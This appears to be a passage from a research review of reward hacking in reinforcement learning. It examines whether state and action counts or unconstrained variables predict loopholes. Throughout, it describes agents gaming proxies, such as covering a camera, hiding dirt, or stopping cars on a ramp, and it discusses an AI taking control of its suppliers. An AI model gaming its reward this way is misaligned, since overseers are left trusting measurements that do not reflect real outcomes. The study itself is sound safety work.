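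The number of actions depends as much on how motor movements can be combined as on the step size. *Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (2018) mostly let each motor of a simulated robot push backwards, push forwards or rest, in every combination, which gives 3^A actions for A motors. For one robot, it allowed only one motor to move at a time, which gives 2A + 1 actions. A robot with six motors would have 729 actions under the first scheme and 13 under the second.

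A reasonable rule is to use the coarsest resolution at which the intended solution and every known loophole still work, but this resolution may be too coarse to represent loopholes that nobody has found yet.

### Actions that work only in some states

Many actions are available only at certain moments, so the full list of actions can be far longer than the list of those that work at any one time. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) trained agents on a small strategy game in which each action includes the map cell of the unit that should act and the cell of the unit to attack. Multiplying the number of options for each part of an action gives about 2.8 million actions on a 4 by 4 map and 3.6 billion on a 24 by 24 map. The agent usually has two units to command on either map, so the chance of picking one of them by choosing a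 cell at random falls from 2 in 16 on the smaller map to 2 in 576 on the larger one.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives several figures for the same agent in Dota 2, a team strategy game. The action format allows up to 30 commands, 4 delays, 189 target units and 81 positions around a target, or 1,837,080 combinations. In two matches against the professional team OG, an average of 8,000 to 80,000 of these were available at each step, depending on the character. The average was 8.1 if we count only commands such as "move" or "attack", without their delays, targets or positions. Fixed rules chose which items to buy, so these figures exclude that choice. For StarCraft II, another strategy game, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* gives about 10^26 possible choices per step.

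Researchers also change the action list to make learning easier. Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020), in *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, collected examples from several competitions. In a Minecraft competition, the winning team gave its agent 10 actions and the runner-up used 216. The Atari game Breakout has 4 actions in its minimal set and 18 in the full set, but the extra 14 have no new effects. An action count therefore describes an interface, which may differ between teams that use the same game.

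### Pixels and text

When an agent receives camera images, counting every possible image greatly overstates the number of states. A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels can take 2^10,000 forms, or about 10^3,010, but a fixed camera without noise can produce at most 6,400 of them in a room with 6,400 states. Counting only the images the camera can produce may instead understate the number of states. The camera in the robot's room shows only the corners, so it can produce just 17 images for all 6,400 states, one for each of the 16 dirt patterns and one for a covered lens.

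It is better to count underlying states, but even this can count the same situation more than once. The Atari simulator stores 10 to 12 kilobytes for each state, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that superfluous data in it made the program list the same situation several times.

Text produces the largest counts. A language model builds its commands out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 100,000 tokens to choose from and commands 200 tokens long, there are 100,000^200 = 10^1000 possible strings, nearly all of them useless. Doubling the command length would give 10^2000 strings, but no one would expect the number of loopholes to grow similarly.

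Most of the possible commands in a text adventure game do nothing. In *Interactive Fiction Games*, Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019) calculate that a 700-word vocabulary allows 700^4, or 240 billion, four-word commands. They suggest that a game might recognize 100 million of these, and that perhaps a hundred would change anything in a given situation. *Language Decision Transformers with Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments* (2023), a later paper on the same collection of games, assumes a 2,000-word vocabulary and counts 1.6 × 10^13 commands, nearly 70 times as many.

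Counting templates, which are commands with blanks such as "put ... in ...", gives a smaller number than counting full commands. *Zork I* has 237 templates with up to two blanks and a vocabulary of 697 words, which makes about 115 million filled-in commands. Human players use far fewer. *NAIL* (2019) extracted 20,263 commands from written solutions to 188 games and found that over 90 percent had one or two words. The 100 most common verbs accounted for 95 percent of those short commands. The solutions represent honest play fairly well, but a loophole may well depend on a command that none of them contains.

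Templates and filled-in commands can also give different impressions of how much one environment exceeds another. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck*, counted both in test environments for language models. ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, has 30 to 40 executable actions at each step and 11 templates. SciWorld, which simulates school science experiments, has 400 to 600 actions and 26 templates. SciWorld is thus about 14 times larger by one count and less than 3 times larger by the other. (For agents that work through software tools, counting tools and permissions avoids strings altogether.)

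States made of text raise a similar problem. *ClawEnvKit* (2026), which generates test environments for software agents, notes that an agent reading emails and conversations faces an effectively infinite state space. In its own environments, however, the state is just the contents of a few simulated databases. The count should cover those contents and not the conversation so far, which is the agent's record of the world. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) instead measures the richness of a state by the average number of characters in its description, which is 3,114 for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. This average is easy to compute, but a wordier description of the same puzzle would raise it.

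### What the usual repairs discard

**Logarithms** make huge counts manageable. The robot's 6,400 combinations become 12.6 bits (the logarithm to base 2), each yes-or-no variable adds 1 bit, and the clock adds 6.6. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) explains that in planning problems, the number of facts and actions grows polynomially with the number of objects, while the number of states grows exponentially with the number of facts. The logarithm of the number of states is therefore close to a count of facts, which is a good reason to use it. It keeps the ranking of environments but obscures how much they differ in size. It also ignores whether a variable is relevant, so the door and the camera add one bit each.

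**Counting distinct effects** means trying every action in a state and counting the different results. At the start, six of the robot's eight actions change something, because waiting and vacuuming the clean centre cell have no effect. If driving into a wall also has no effect, an average of 4.8 actions per state change something across the 6,144 reachable states. Hausknecht and colleagues automate this for text games. Their software saves the game, tries a command, checks whether any object has changed, and restores the save. It occasionally misses changes that the game records outside its objects.

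The method has a more serious gap for studying loopholes, because it counts changes to the file system and reading a file makes none. It therefore misses when an agent opens a file that contains the answers, an exploit that several of the planted-loophole experiments detect. Including this exploit requires counting new information that reaches the agent as an effect.

**Merging equivalent states** reduces the count the most. Laidlaw and colleagues merge two states if they show the same screen, give the same reward for each action and lead to the same next states. If we apply this to the cleaning robot using only the proxy reward and ignoring the screen, states that differ only in the door or the vases merge. While the camera is uncovered and at least one corner is dirty, the robot's position and the dirt pattern still matter, which gives 25 × 15 = 375 states. In every other state the robot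 earns 4 per step whatever it does, so those states merge into one, for a total of 376.

That single merged state contains both the room that is really clean and the room with a covered camera. Both get the same proxy reward, so a count based on that reward misses the difference that creates the loophole. Merging only states that are equivalent under both the proxy and the true reward preserves this difference and leaves a little under 3,000 states, but it requires an explicit definition of the true reward.

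### What to report

Another team can reproduce a count if the report includes:

- every state variable with its number of values, and any variable left out, with the reason;
- the resolution of each continuous variable, and the count at one finer resolution;
- the starting states, the episode length and the duration of one step;
- both the full product and the number of reachable states, and whether the latter comes from a complete search;
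- the full number of actions, the average number that have an effect, and the test for an effect;
- for text, the vocabulary, the maximum length and any templates;
- the rule for merging states and the reward it uses.

For the cleaning robot, the entry could read: "There are 6,400 combinations of position, dirt, vases, door and camera. A complete search from the centre, with no step limit, reached 6,144 of them. The robot has 8 actions, of which 4.8 on average change the state. No states were merged."

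## Do state and action counts predict loopholes?

Theory and experiment give little support to the idea that larger environments have more loopholes. If larger environments did have more, state and action counts should rise roughly with the number of loopholes, however arbitrary the counts are.

### What the theory settles

Under the formal definition, a proxy and a true reward are hackable if they rank at least two policies in opposite orders. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* shows that whether two such policies exist depends on which policies are considered. In the earlier three-room example, where the true reward is 1 per clean room, a proxy that ignores only the kitchen is unhackable because the robot must choose a fixed set of rooms.

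The rewards become hackable if the robot can toss a coin to decide what to clean. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic only on heads averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. A policy that cleans only the attic scores 1 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy but lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues consider environments with finitely many states, all reachable, and at least two actions, and they allow every policy that picks actions at random with probabilities set by the current state. They prove that two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same return and so can't guide learning.

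The proof relies on expected return being a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Adjusting a randomized policy can shift these frequencies slightly in any direction the environment allows. Unless the expected returns for the two rewards increase fastest in exactly the same direction, some small shift raises one return and lowers the other. This is still true among policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, because that set also leaves room for small shifts in every direction.

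For a finite set of policies, however, if at least two behave differently, then any true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward and still distinguishes between some of them. The proof gradually changes the true reward until two policies that were ranked differently tie, and stops before they swap places. The policies that never randomise form a finite set, though it can be huge. The cleaning robot has about 10^5,549 of them. The result guarantees that an unhackable proxy exists, but not that the proxy a designer has already chosen is unhackable.

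None of these results gives the rate at which loopholes occur. The theorem for random policies applies equally to a room with 37 states and a game with 34 million. It also doesn't reflect the most important repair to the robot's room, which is putting the camera behind glass. The robot can then no longer fake a clean room, but a fast route that breaks a vase still earns more proxy reward than a careful one, so the rewards remain hackable. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". They suggest that future work could ignore reversals that reduce true reward only slightly, and weight reversals by how likely training is to encounter them.

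The definition gives the hypothesis a little support. If a designer adds an action or a room and changes nothing else, every old policy is still available and earns what it did before. The addition can therefore make an unhackable pair of rewards hackable, but not the reverse. This is of little use to an experimenter, though, because almost every pair is already hackable if the agent can randomise.

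### The most direct test

Karwowski and colleagues measured how much true reward an agent loses as it pursues a proxy harder, and tested whether the loss depends on the size of the environment. They were studying Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, this typically means that true reward rises at first as the agent gets better at the proxy, then falls.

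Their measure of the fall is the normalised drop height. They rescale both rewards so that the worst possible policy has a return of 0 and the best has a return of 1. They then compute a series of policies π_λ, where λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent acts at random, and at λ = 1 it does as well as possible on the proxy. The definition is

NDH = J_true(π_1) − max over λ of J_true(π_λ),

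which is the true return at the end minus the highest true return along the way. If the true return climbs to 0.80 and finishes at 0.65, the formula gives −0.15. The paper's plots and results use the opposite sign, so that a larger drop has a larger positive value, and the figures below follow the plots.

Karwowski and colleagues ran their main experiment on several kinds of small environment: grids with sides of 2 to 14 cells, grids with a cliff the agent could fall off, branching trees, and environments with 2 to 512 states in which random numbers determined where each action led. In each one, they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and made a series of proxies by blending in more and more of the other. The true reward dropped in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases.

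That figure depends on the mix of environments, and it can't isolate the effect of size because many settings varied at once. The researchers therefore generated new sets of random environments, varying one property at a time. The standard version had 8 to 64 states and 2 to 16 actions. The table shows how strongly each property correlated with the size of the drop.

| Property | Correlation with the drop (r) | Share of variation explained |
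| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance between proxy and true reward | 0.29 | 8.4% |
| Share of reward values set to zero | −0.09 | 0.8% |
| Weight on later rewards | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| Number of actions | −0.06 | 0.4% |
| Number of states | −0.01 | 0.01% |

The number of states had no detectable effect (r = −0.012, p = 0.41). A second run with larger environments gave almost the same correlation. If the relationship is linear, the second run limits the effect of adding 100 states to a change of between −0.0008 and +0.0002 in the average drop, on a scale where 1 is the whole range of the true reward.

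The number of actions had a statistically significant effect, but a tiny one in the wrong direction for the hypothesis: environments with more actions had slightly smaller drops. The paper calls the impact surprisingly significant, which is hard to square with 0.4 percent of the variation. (Its p-value also implies about 9,000 data points or more, although the paper gives N = 1,000. The likely explanation is that each environment supplied about ten proxies. Those aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.)

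The distance between the two rewards mattered far more. Karwowski and colleagues measure it as the angle between them, after removing differences that can't affect how the rewards rank policies. An angle of zero means the rankings are identical.

They explain the drop geometrically. The possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces, and training moves through it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90 degrees, the true reward also rises at first. When training reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward. This is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is smaller.

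The true reward can drop even in a small environment. In the paper's worked example, which has two states and two actions, it rises and then falls.

### Why random environments may mislead

Karwowski and colleagues made their proxy rewards by the same method in environments of every size, so larger environments didn't get worse proxies. In practice, complexity may change the quality of the proxy more than anything else. As environments grow, human designers may well make more of the false assumptions that Krakovna and colleagues describe, which would increase the distance between the proxy and the true reward. The results are therefore evidence against an effect of size when proxies are equally good, but they are compatible with size mattering only because it makes the proxy worse.

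Random environments also lack the structure that many loopholes depend on. In the one-property-at-a-time tests, each action scattered the agent across many states with random probabilities, so adding states gave a single action less control over where the agent ended up. By contrast, the cleaning robot can cover its camera from anywhere, and that one action reliably and permanently stops the camera from showing what is on the floor.

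A random environment has no intended way of working, so it can represent flawed rewards but not the broken constraints that Dharna and colleagues also describe. The error in its proxy reward is random noise spread over the states, whereas a real proxy tends to go wrong systematically, for instance when it depends on a sensor that the agent can block.

The agents were also unusual in that they were planning algorithms with complete knowledge of the environment, so they didn't have to find exploits by exploring. In ordinary training, a larger environment might make a loophole harder for the agent to find or give it more time to find one, and this experiment can't detect either effect.

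Drop height measures lost true reward, so it can't distinguish one serious loophole from five that lead to the same loss. A null result for drop height is therefore only indirect evidence about the number of loopholes.

### Finer actions in a traffic simulator

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used environments that people had designed to resemble real problems. They trained agents in four simulators, with nine faulty proxy rewards between them:

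- **Traffic.** The agent controls the acceleration of a few cars among simulated human drivers, either where a ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one.
- **Epidemic response.** Each day the agent tightens, loosens or keeps the social-distancing rules in a simulated city based on Austin, Texas, and sees test results but not true infection numbers.
- **Blood glucose.** Every five minutes the agent chooses an insulin dose for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.
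- **Riverraid.** In this Atari game, the agent flies a plane over a river using 18 possible actions.

One of their traffic experiments changed the number of actions but kept the road, the cars and the reward the same. The agent's network produced an acceleration, and the researchers rounded it to the nearest multiple of a step size. If accelerations ran from −1 to 1, steps of 0.5 would give 5 possible actions per car and steps of 0.1 would give 21. With four cars, there would be 625 possible combinations of actions at the larger step size and 194,481 at the smaller one. As the steps got smaller, the proxy reward stayed roughly level and the true reward fell.

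More actions went with more hacking here, the opposite of the pattern in the random environments, but finer steps also make the agent a more precise driver. The experiment can't show whether the harm came from the number of actions or from the extra precision. Pan and colleagues treat resolution as a measure of the agent's capability, alongside network size and training length. Adding useless actions, such as a button that does nothing, would help separate the two explanations because it would raise the count without improving the driving.

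The result is harder to interpret because the proxy reward stayed flat. An agent that finds a new loophole should normally get a higher proxy reward, but these agents' policies were worse for the designer and no better by the proxy. The agents may have switched from driving as intended to an exploit with the same proxy reward, or they may have learned a different policy for some other reason.

In one version of the ramp task from the same work, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is a short average commute. Agents with small networks merged onto the highway, while those with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This kept the highway moving fast but left the stopped passengers stuck. The roads and available actions were the same in both cases, so a count of states or actions would be the same too.

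The simulators' action counts don't support the hypothesis either. In the epidemic simulator, which has 3 actions, the true reward fell with one of two faulty proxies. In Riverraid, which has 18 actions, it fell with neither of two, although some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level. This comparison is only an illustration, because there are so few cases and the researchers picked the proxies by hand.

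### Tests since 2025

The experiments above are three and four years old, and their agents were planning algorithms and neural networks trained on one task at a time. Some newer tests vary size more directly, but none counts the accidental loopholes in designed environments of different sizes.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports that exploitation by an ordinary learning agent increases with grid complexity. The agent had to reach a goal worth 10 points, and the grid also contained traps that paid a misleading 4 points. Visits to the traps did rise with the size of the grid, but so did the number of traps and the time limit:

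| Grid | Traps | Step limit | Trap visits in last 100 episodes | Visits per trap per 1,000 steps allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 by 6 | 1 | 40 | 16.2 | 4.1 |
| 8 by 8 | 2 | 60 | 111 | 9.3 |
| 10 by 10 | 3 | 80 | 141 | 5.9 |

The last column adjusts for both, and the steady rise disappears. The adjustment is crude, because episodes can end early and the paper elsewhere gives a limit of 40 steps per episode. If that limit applies to every grid, the rates are 4.1, 13.9 and 11.8, and the largest grid still has a lower rate than the middle one. The choice of learning algorithm appears to matter much more. On the 10 by 10 grid, Singha also reports 4,289.5 trap visits for another standard algorithm, about 30 times as many as for the first.

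*MONA* (2025) varied the size of a grid while keeping its loophole the same. In the Camera Dropbox environment, an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent should deliver only one. But the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then push every box into the hole.

The experiment tested a training method that stops agents from planning such multi-step hacks. The researchers varied the agent's horizon, which is how many steps ahead it optimised its reward. With a short horizon the agent failed to finish the task, with a longer one it delivered one box as intended, and with an even longer one it blocked the camera. On larger grids both the intended solution and the hack took more steps, so the agent needed a longer horizon for each. The pattern was otherwise similar at every size.

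A second experiment varied the length of the hack by using see-through boxes, so that the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes the hack required, the further ahead the agent could plan without resorting to it. The length of the hack therefore predicted when agents would use it, whereas a larger grid mostly made everything take more steps. Both experiments included a loophole by design, so neither can show whether larger environments acquire more loopholes by accident.

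Osei tested whether a designed loophole survives changes of layout. In a check before training, a hand-written policy that hid dirt under a rug earned the maximum proxy reward of 24 and a true reward of 0 on all 20 random layouts. A policy that always took the dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 on the proxy reward and 3.6 on the true reward. The loophole was present in every layout because the sensor never detects hidden dirt, wherever the dirt and the bin are.

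*Hack-Verifiable Environments* offers some evidence about language models, because its games become harder in different ways. Adding a disk to the Tower of Hanoi triples the number of states and roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution. Shuffling a 15-tile sliding puzzle more times leaves the number of reachable states unchanged at about 10 trillion. Hacking rose with difficulty in both games. A state count could have predicted the rise in the Tower of Hanoi but not in the sliding puzzle, so difficulty explains the results better.

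*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) is the broadest recent comparison but the least useful for this question. It covers 15 environments and five learning algorithms. Among 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, it reports hacking in 28.7 percent of those from Atari games and 16.2 percent of those from MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots.

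MuJoCo has continuous actions, so its action count is effectively unlimited, but the two groups also differ in their goals, their rewards and what counts as a hack. The comparison therefore isn't evidence that bigger action spaces reduce hacking. The study's larger dataset doesn't remove these differences, and the researchers' own detectors labelled the other 13,091 episodes.

Shihab and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment of 600 runs in which one factor was the complexity of the reward function, not the size of the environment. More complex rewards raised the hacking rate by 9.4 percentage points, while rewards better aligned with the true objective lowered it by 31.2 points. The larger effect of alignment fits what Karwowski and colleagues found about distance, but it may partly reflect how hacking was detected. Some of the detectors compare the proxy with the true reward, so if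 they also labelled these runs, poorly aligned rewards would trigger them more easily.

### What raw size can predict

State and action counts are poor predictors of how many loopholes an environment has. The strongest evidence is that state count had no effect in random environments. In the designed environments, loopholes came from particular sensors and rewards, which is weaker evidence. No study has yet ruled out an indirect effect, in which designers write worse proxy rewards for larger environments. Testing this would require having people design rewards for environments of different sizes, then measuring how far each proxy was from the true reward.

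Counts are more useful for predicting how an agent searches. Suppose the cleaning robot picks each of its eight actions at random, as many agents roughly do at the start of training. The chance that it covers the camera within 20 steps is

1 − (7/8)^20 ≈ 93 percent.

Enlarging the grid to 50 by 50 doesn't change the robot's chance of covering the camera within 20 steps, but it makes cleaning all four corners in that time impossible, so the robot would have even less opportunity to learn the intended solution. If we instead add 100 buttons that do nothing, the robot has 108 actions, and its chance of covering the camera in 20 steps falls to about 17 percent. All three versions of the room have the same loophole, but an early estimate of the exploit rate would make the one with the most actions look safest.

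## Counting the state variables a reward leaves unconstrained

State and action counts treat every variable alike. A more selective measure counts only the unconstrained variables, whose values do not affect the proxy reward, because the agent has no direct incentive to look after them. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), a reply to *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), describes a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables.

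Russell wrote "often", and the qualification matters. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, imagines an AI that makes widgets. If it has to make as many as possible, it gains from ever more control over the world. If it has to make 15, it can simply do its job. But suppose that chance events disturb production and the reward is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. The expected reward is then

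−Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)².

Ordinary good work is enough to make the second term small. The first term gives the AI a reason to reduce the variance towards zero, for example by building excess capacity or taking control of its suppliers. Even a modest target can therefore lead to extreme behaviour when the world is unpredictable.

The cleaning robot's reward is also limited to at most 4 per step. The robot gains nothing from touching the door, but if visitors kept bringing in dirt, it could protect its reward by shutting them out.

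### When one omission is enough

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a mathematical model of when an incomplete reward does harm. In the model, a person values L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The person gives a robot a proxy reward that includes only J of them, where J is less than L. The robot then changes the world bit by bit until it can't raise the proxy any further.

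Two constraints limit the robot. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so once it runs out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute i also has a lower bound, b_i.

Their first theorem is that if the robot settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound. Otherwise the robot could reduce that attribute a little, use the freed resource to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. This need not be a disaster, because the lower bound may be tolerable.

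The second theorem gives the condition for unlimited loss. For any utility level u, however low, the possible states with a utility of at least u must form a compact set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than u. When this condition holds and just one omitted attribute has a low enough lower bound, the robot will eventually push utility down to u or below, whichever attributes the proxy includes and however the robot optimises it.

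Compactness guarantees that, among the possible states with a utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can still raise the proxy score by giving up some of an omitted attribute and moving the resource to an attribute the proxy includes. The new score is higher than that of any state with a utility of at least u, so a robot that keeps raising the proxy must end up with a utility below u.

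The condition typically holds when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before, but it fails when attributes are perfect substitutes. For example, if utility is the sum of two attributes that share a budget of 10 units, moving all the units from one to the other leaves utility at 10.

A small example shows how large the losses can get. Suppose four attributes share a budget of 20 units, and an attribute with s units contributes 1 − 2^(−s) to utility. Each extra unit adds less utility than the last, and each further unit below zero roughly doubles the loss. Utility is highest when each attribute gets 5 units.

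| Attributes left out of the proxy | Lower bound | Final utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | any | 3.9 |
| 1 of 4 | −10 | −1,020 |
| 3 of 4 | −10 | −3,068 |
| 1 of 4 | −20 | −1,048,572 |

Leaving out three attributes instead of one triples the damage, while reducing the lower bound on attribute values from −10 to −20 multiplies the damage by about a thousand. If attributes can fall far enough, an experimenter learns little from counting the omitted attributes beyond whether there are any.

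A larger environment could still make the first omission more likely. If a designer has an independent 5 percent chance of forgetting each attribute, the chance of forgetting at least one is 40 percent with 10 attributes and 92 percent with 50.

### When the number of omissions matters

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends online content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Whichever two attributes the proxy included, optimizing it eventually pushed utility below its starting level.

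The loss in this example is limited, though. Resource use depends on the square of each attribute, so an attribute at −5 uses as much as one at +5, and the robot gains nothing by going below zero. We can therefore set the lower bounds to zero. A robot that maximises the sum of J attributes gives each of them 10/√J and the others nothing, so the final utility is J × 10/√J = 10√J.

| Attributes in the proxy | Final utility | Loss | Angle between proxy and true reward |
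| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 60° |
| 2 | 14.1 | 5.9 | 45° |
| 3 | 17.3 | 2.7 | 30° |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 0° |

In this example, the count predicts the loss exactly, and the last column shows why. If we write each reward as a list of weights, the true reward is (1, 1, 1, 1) and a proxy with two attributes is (1, 1, 0, 0). The robot's share of the best possible utility equals the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and each extra omission widens that angle by a known amount. Karwowski and colleagues found that a similar angle predicted lost reward in random environments far better than the number of states did.

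The table measures loss relative to the best possible state, but the system may have started elsewhere. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a utility of 16. A robot that shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement raises utility to 20 before lowering it to 14.1. An experimenter who stopped halfway would conclude that the proxy was harmless.

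The count also stops working when some attributes matter more than others. If advertising revenue has three times the weight of each of the other three attributes, the best possible utility is 34.6. Leaving out revenue alone lowers it by 17.3, while leaving out the other three together lowers it by only 4.6.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's measure of an attribute's sensitivity would help with this. They define it as the change in utility per unit of resource spent on the attribute. If a robot wastes no resources, a proxy made up of the most sensitive attributes is sure to raise utility at first. But the sensitivities change as the robot changes the world, so an omission that is harmless at the start can become serious later.

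A proxy can also go badly wrong without omitting anything, a case their model doesn't cover. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that increase with every attribute people value but trade them off at the wrong rates. They consider the states in which an agent can't raise one attribute without lowering another. They prove that if the attributes have limits, then for each of these states, however little people like it, some such proxy will lead the agent there. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but some proxies would make it sacrifice satisfaction completely.

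The same thing can happen in the content example. With four equally important attributes, a proxy that omits none of them but gives revenue 100 times the weight of each of the others ends at a utility of 10.3, barely better than the 10 it would reach with revenue alone. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such proxies exist, not how likely an agent is to be trained on one.

### The counting procedure

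In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, every omitted attribute competes with the proxy for resources. In a real environment many variables don't. A useful count has to separate the two, which takes five steps:

1. List the state variables.
2. Change each one in turn, in several different states, and recompute the proxy reward. Keep the variables that never affect it.
3. Drop those the agent cannot change.
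4. Drop those nobody values.
5. Keep those that are coupled, meaning that the agent can gain proxy reward by disturbing them.

The cleaning robot's room has nine state variables: the robot's position, the dirt in each of the four corners, the two vases, the door and the camera. The proxy reward depends on the corners and the camera, so the position, the door and the two vases are the four unconstrained variables. The position counts as unconstrained because it affects which corners the robot can clean later but not the reward for the present state. Step 2 requires several states because dirt in the corners has no effect on the reward once the robot has covered the camera.

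The robot can change all four, and the designer values only the vases, so two variables remain after step 4. Both are coupled, because the two-move detour that spares the vases lowers the robot's proxy reward by 3 points in a 20-step episode and by 4 points in any longer one. This loss is worth reporting along with the count, because it is almost 9 percent of the fastest route's reward over 20 steps but only about 1 percent over 100 steps.

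To test for coupling, we protect every valued variable at once, find the best proxy reward, and then lift the protection from one variable at a time to see whether the reward goes up. Testing the vases separately would wrongly suggest that neither is coupled, because a robot forbidden to break one can drive over the other and lose no time.

If the room had only one vase, the robot could avoid it without losing reward by going along the other three sides. Removing one of the two vases therefore lowers the coupled count from 2 to 0.

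The test must also rule out covering the camera, because a robot that has covered it has no reason to break a vase. If the robot could cover the camera, the test would detect no coupled variables. Putting the camera behind glass would then seem to create a problem with the vases, although it would only reveal an existing one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that keeps every attribute the proxy reward omits at its starting value. They prove that, with a suitable proxy, any proxy reward this robot gains is matched by an equal gain in utility. To follow that rule for the vases, the cleaning robot would have to take the detour and accept the longer route.

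### Omitted values and corruptible measurements

The coupled count handles irrelevant variables much better than a state count does. Step 3 removes the clock on the wall, for example, because the robot can't change it. Yet the count gives no warning about the camera:

| Version of the room | State variables | Unconstrained | Also valued | Coupled | Ways to fake a clean room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
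| Original | 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| With the clock | 10 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| With one vase | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Camera behind glass | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Step 2 excludes the camera because the reward depends on it. Removing a vase reduces the coupled count to zero but leaves the room's most damaging loophole open. Fitting the glass closes that loophole, and the coupled count stays the same.

The vases and the camera are different problems. The proxy reward omits the vases, so breaking one in a clean room lowers the true reward from 6 to 5 and leaves the proxy reward at 4. The camera is a measurement that the agent can corrupt: covering it while all four corners are dirty raises the proxy reward from 0 to 4 and leaves the true reward at 2. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model cannot represent the camera problem, because their proxy takes the true values of its attributes as input, not measurements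 of them.

A result from Cross and colleagues is closer to the camera example. Suppose an environment has a finite number of states, and people give each state a value between 0 and 1, but none gets a 1. If the proxy may be wrong about even one state, some proxy will lead a strong enough optimiser to the worst state. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. A proxy that values three settings correctly but gives the crash a 1 leads the agent to cause the crash. Both switches affect this proxy, so the number of unconstrained variables is zero.

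The railway example also suggests how size could matter. One wrong setting is one of four possible settings with two switches, but one of 1,024 with ten. An experimenter who checks the proxy on randomly chosen states is much less likely to notice the error in the larger system.

A second count would at least flag the camera, because it would include every variable that affects the proxy reward, that the agent can change, and that nobody values for its own sake. In the table, this count would be 1 for the first three rooms and 0 for the room with the glass, which matches the number of ways to fake a clean room. But it will give false alarms elsewhere, because many well-designed rewards use such variables. For example, a game may award points for passing markers along a racetrack, and those markers are harmless if the only practical way to pass them is to race. To tell harmless variables from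 exploitable ones, the experimenter has to trace how the agent's actions affect the reward.

### A test on nine faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues' simulators offer a rough test of whether omissions predict harm. Pan and colleagues sort their nine faulty proxy rewards into three types. Misweighted rewards include the right goals but weight them incorrectly. Rewards with the wrong concept replace one quantity with another. The only reward with the wrong scope measures the right thing in just part of the environment.

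The fourth column of the table below, which is not in their paper, shows whether each proxy's description omits something the true reward depends on.

| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Type | Omits a value? | True reward fell? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighted | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighted | No | Yes |
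| Traffic | Speed instead of commute time | Wrong concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Wrong scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalty for health costs too small | Misweighted | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost ignored | Wrong concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighted | No | No |
| Riverraid | Surviving and rarely shooting, instead of game score | Wrong concept | Yes | No |
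| Blood glucose | Health risk instead of cost | Wrong concept | Yes | Yes |

The true reward fell for four of the five proxies that omit a value and for one of the four that don't. This is weak evidence that omissions matter, because a split at least this favourable would turn up by chance about one time in six if they made no difference.

Other results in the same paper weaken the pattern further. The misweighted Riverraid reward has a "no" in the last column, but when the researchers trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell. Their test for detecting bad policies includes one misweighted reward on each of two road layouts, and one of the researchers judged 7 of 10 policies problematic on one layout and 9 of 12 on the other. The table has only two misweighted traffic rewards, so one of those in the test is presumably the reward with too small a penalty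 for acceleration, which also has a "no". If both entries became "yes", the true reward would have fallen for three of the four misweighted proxies, and the difference would almost disappear.

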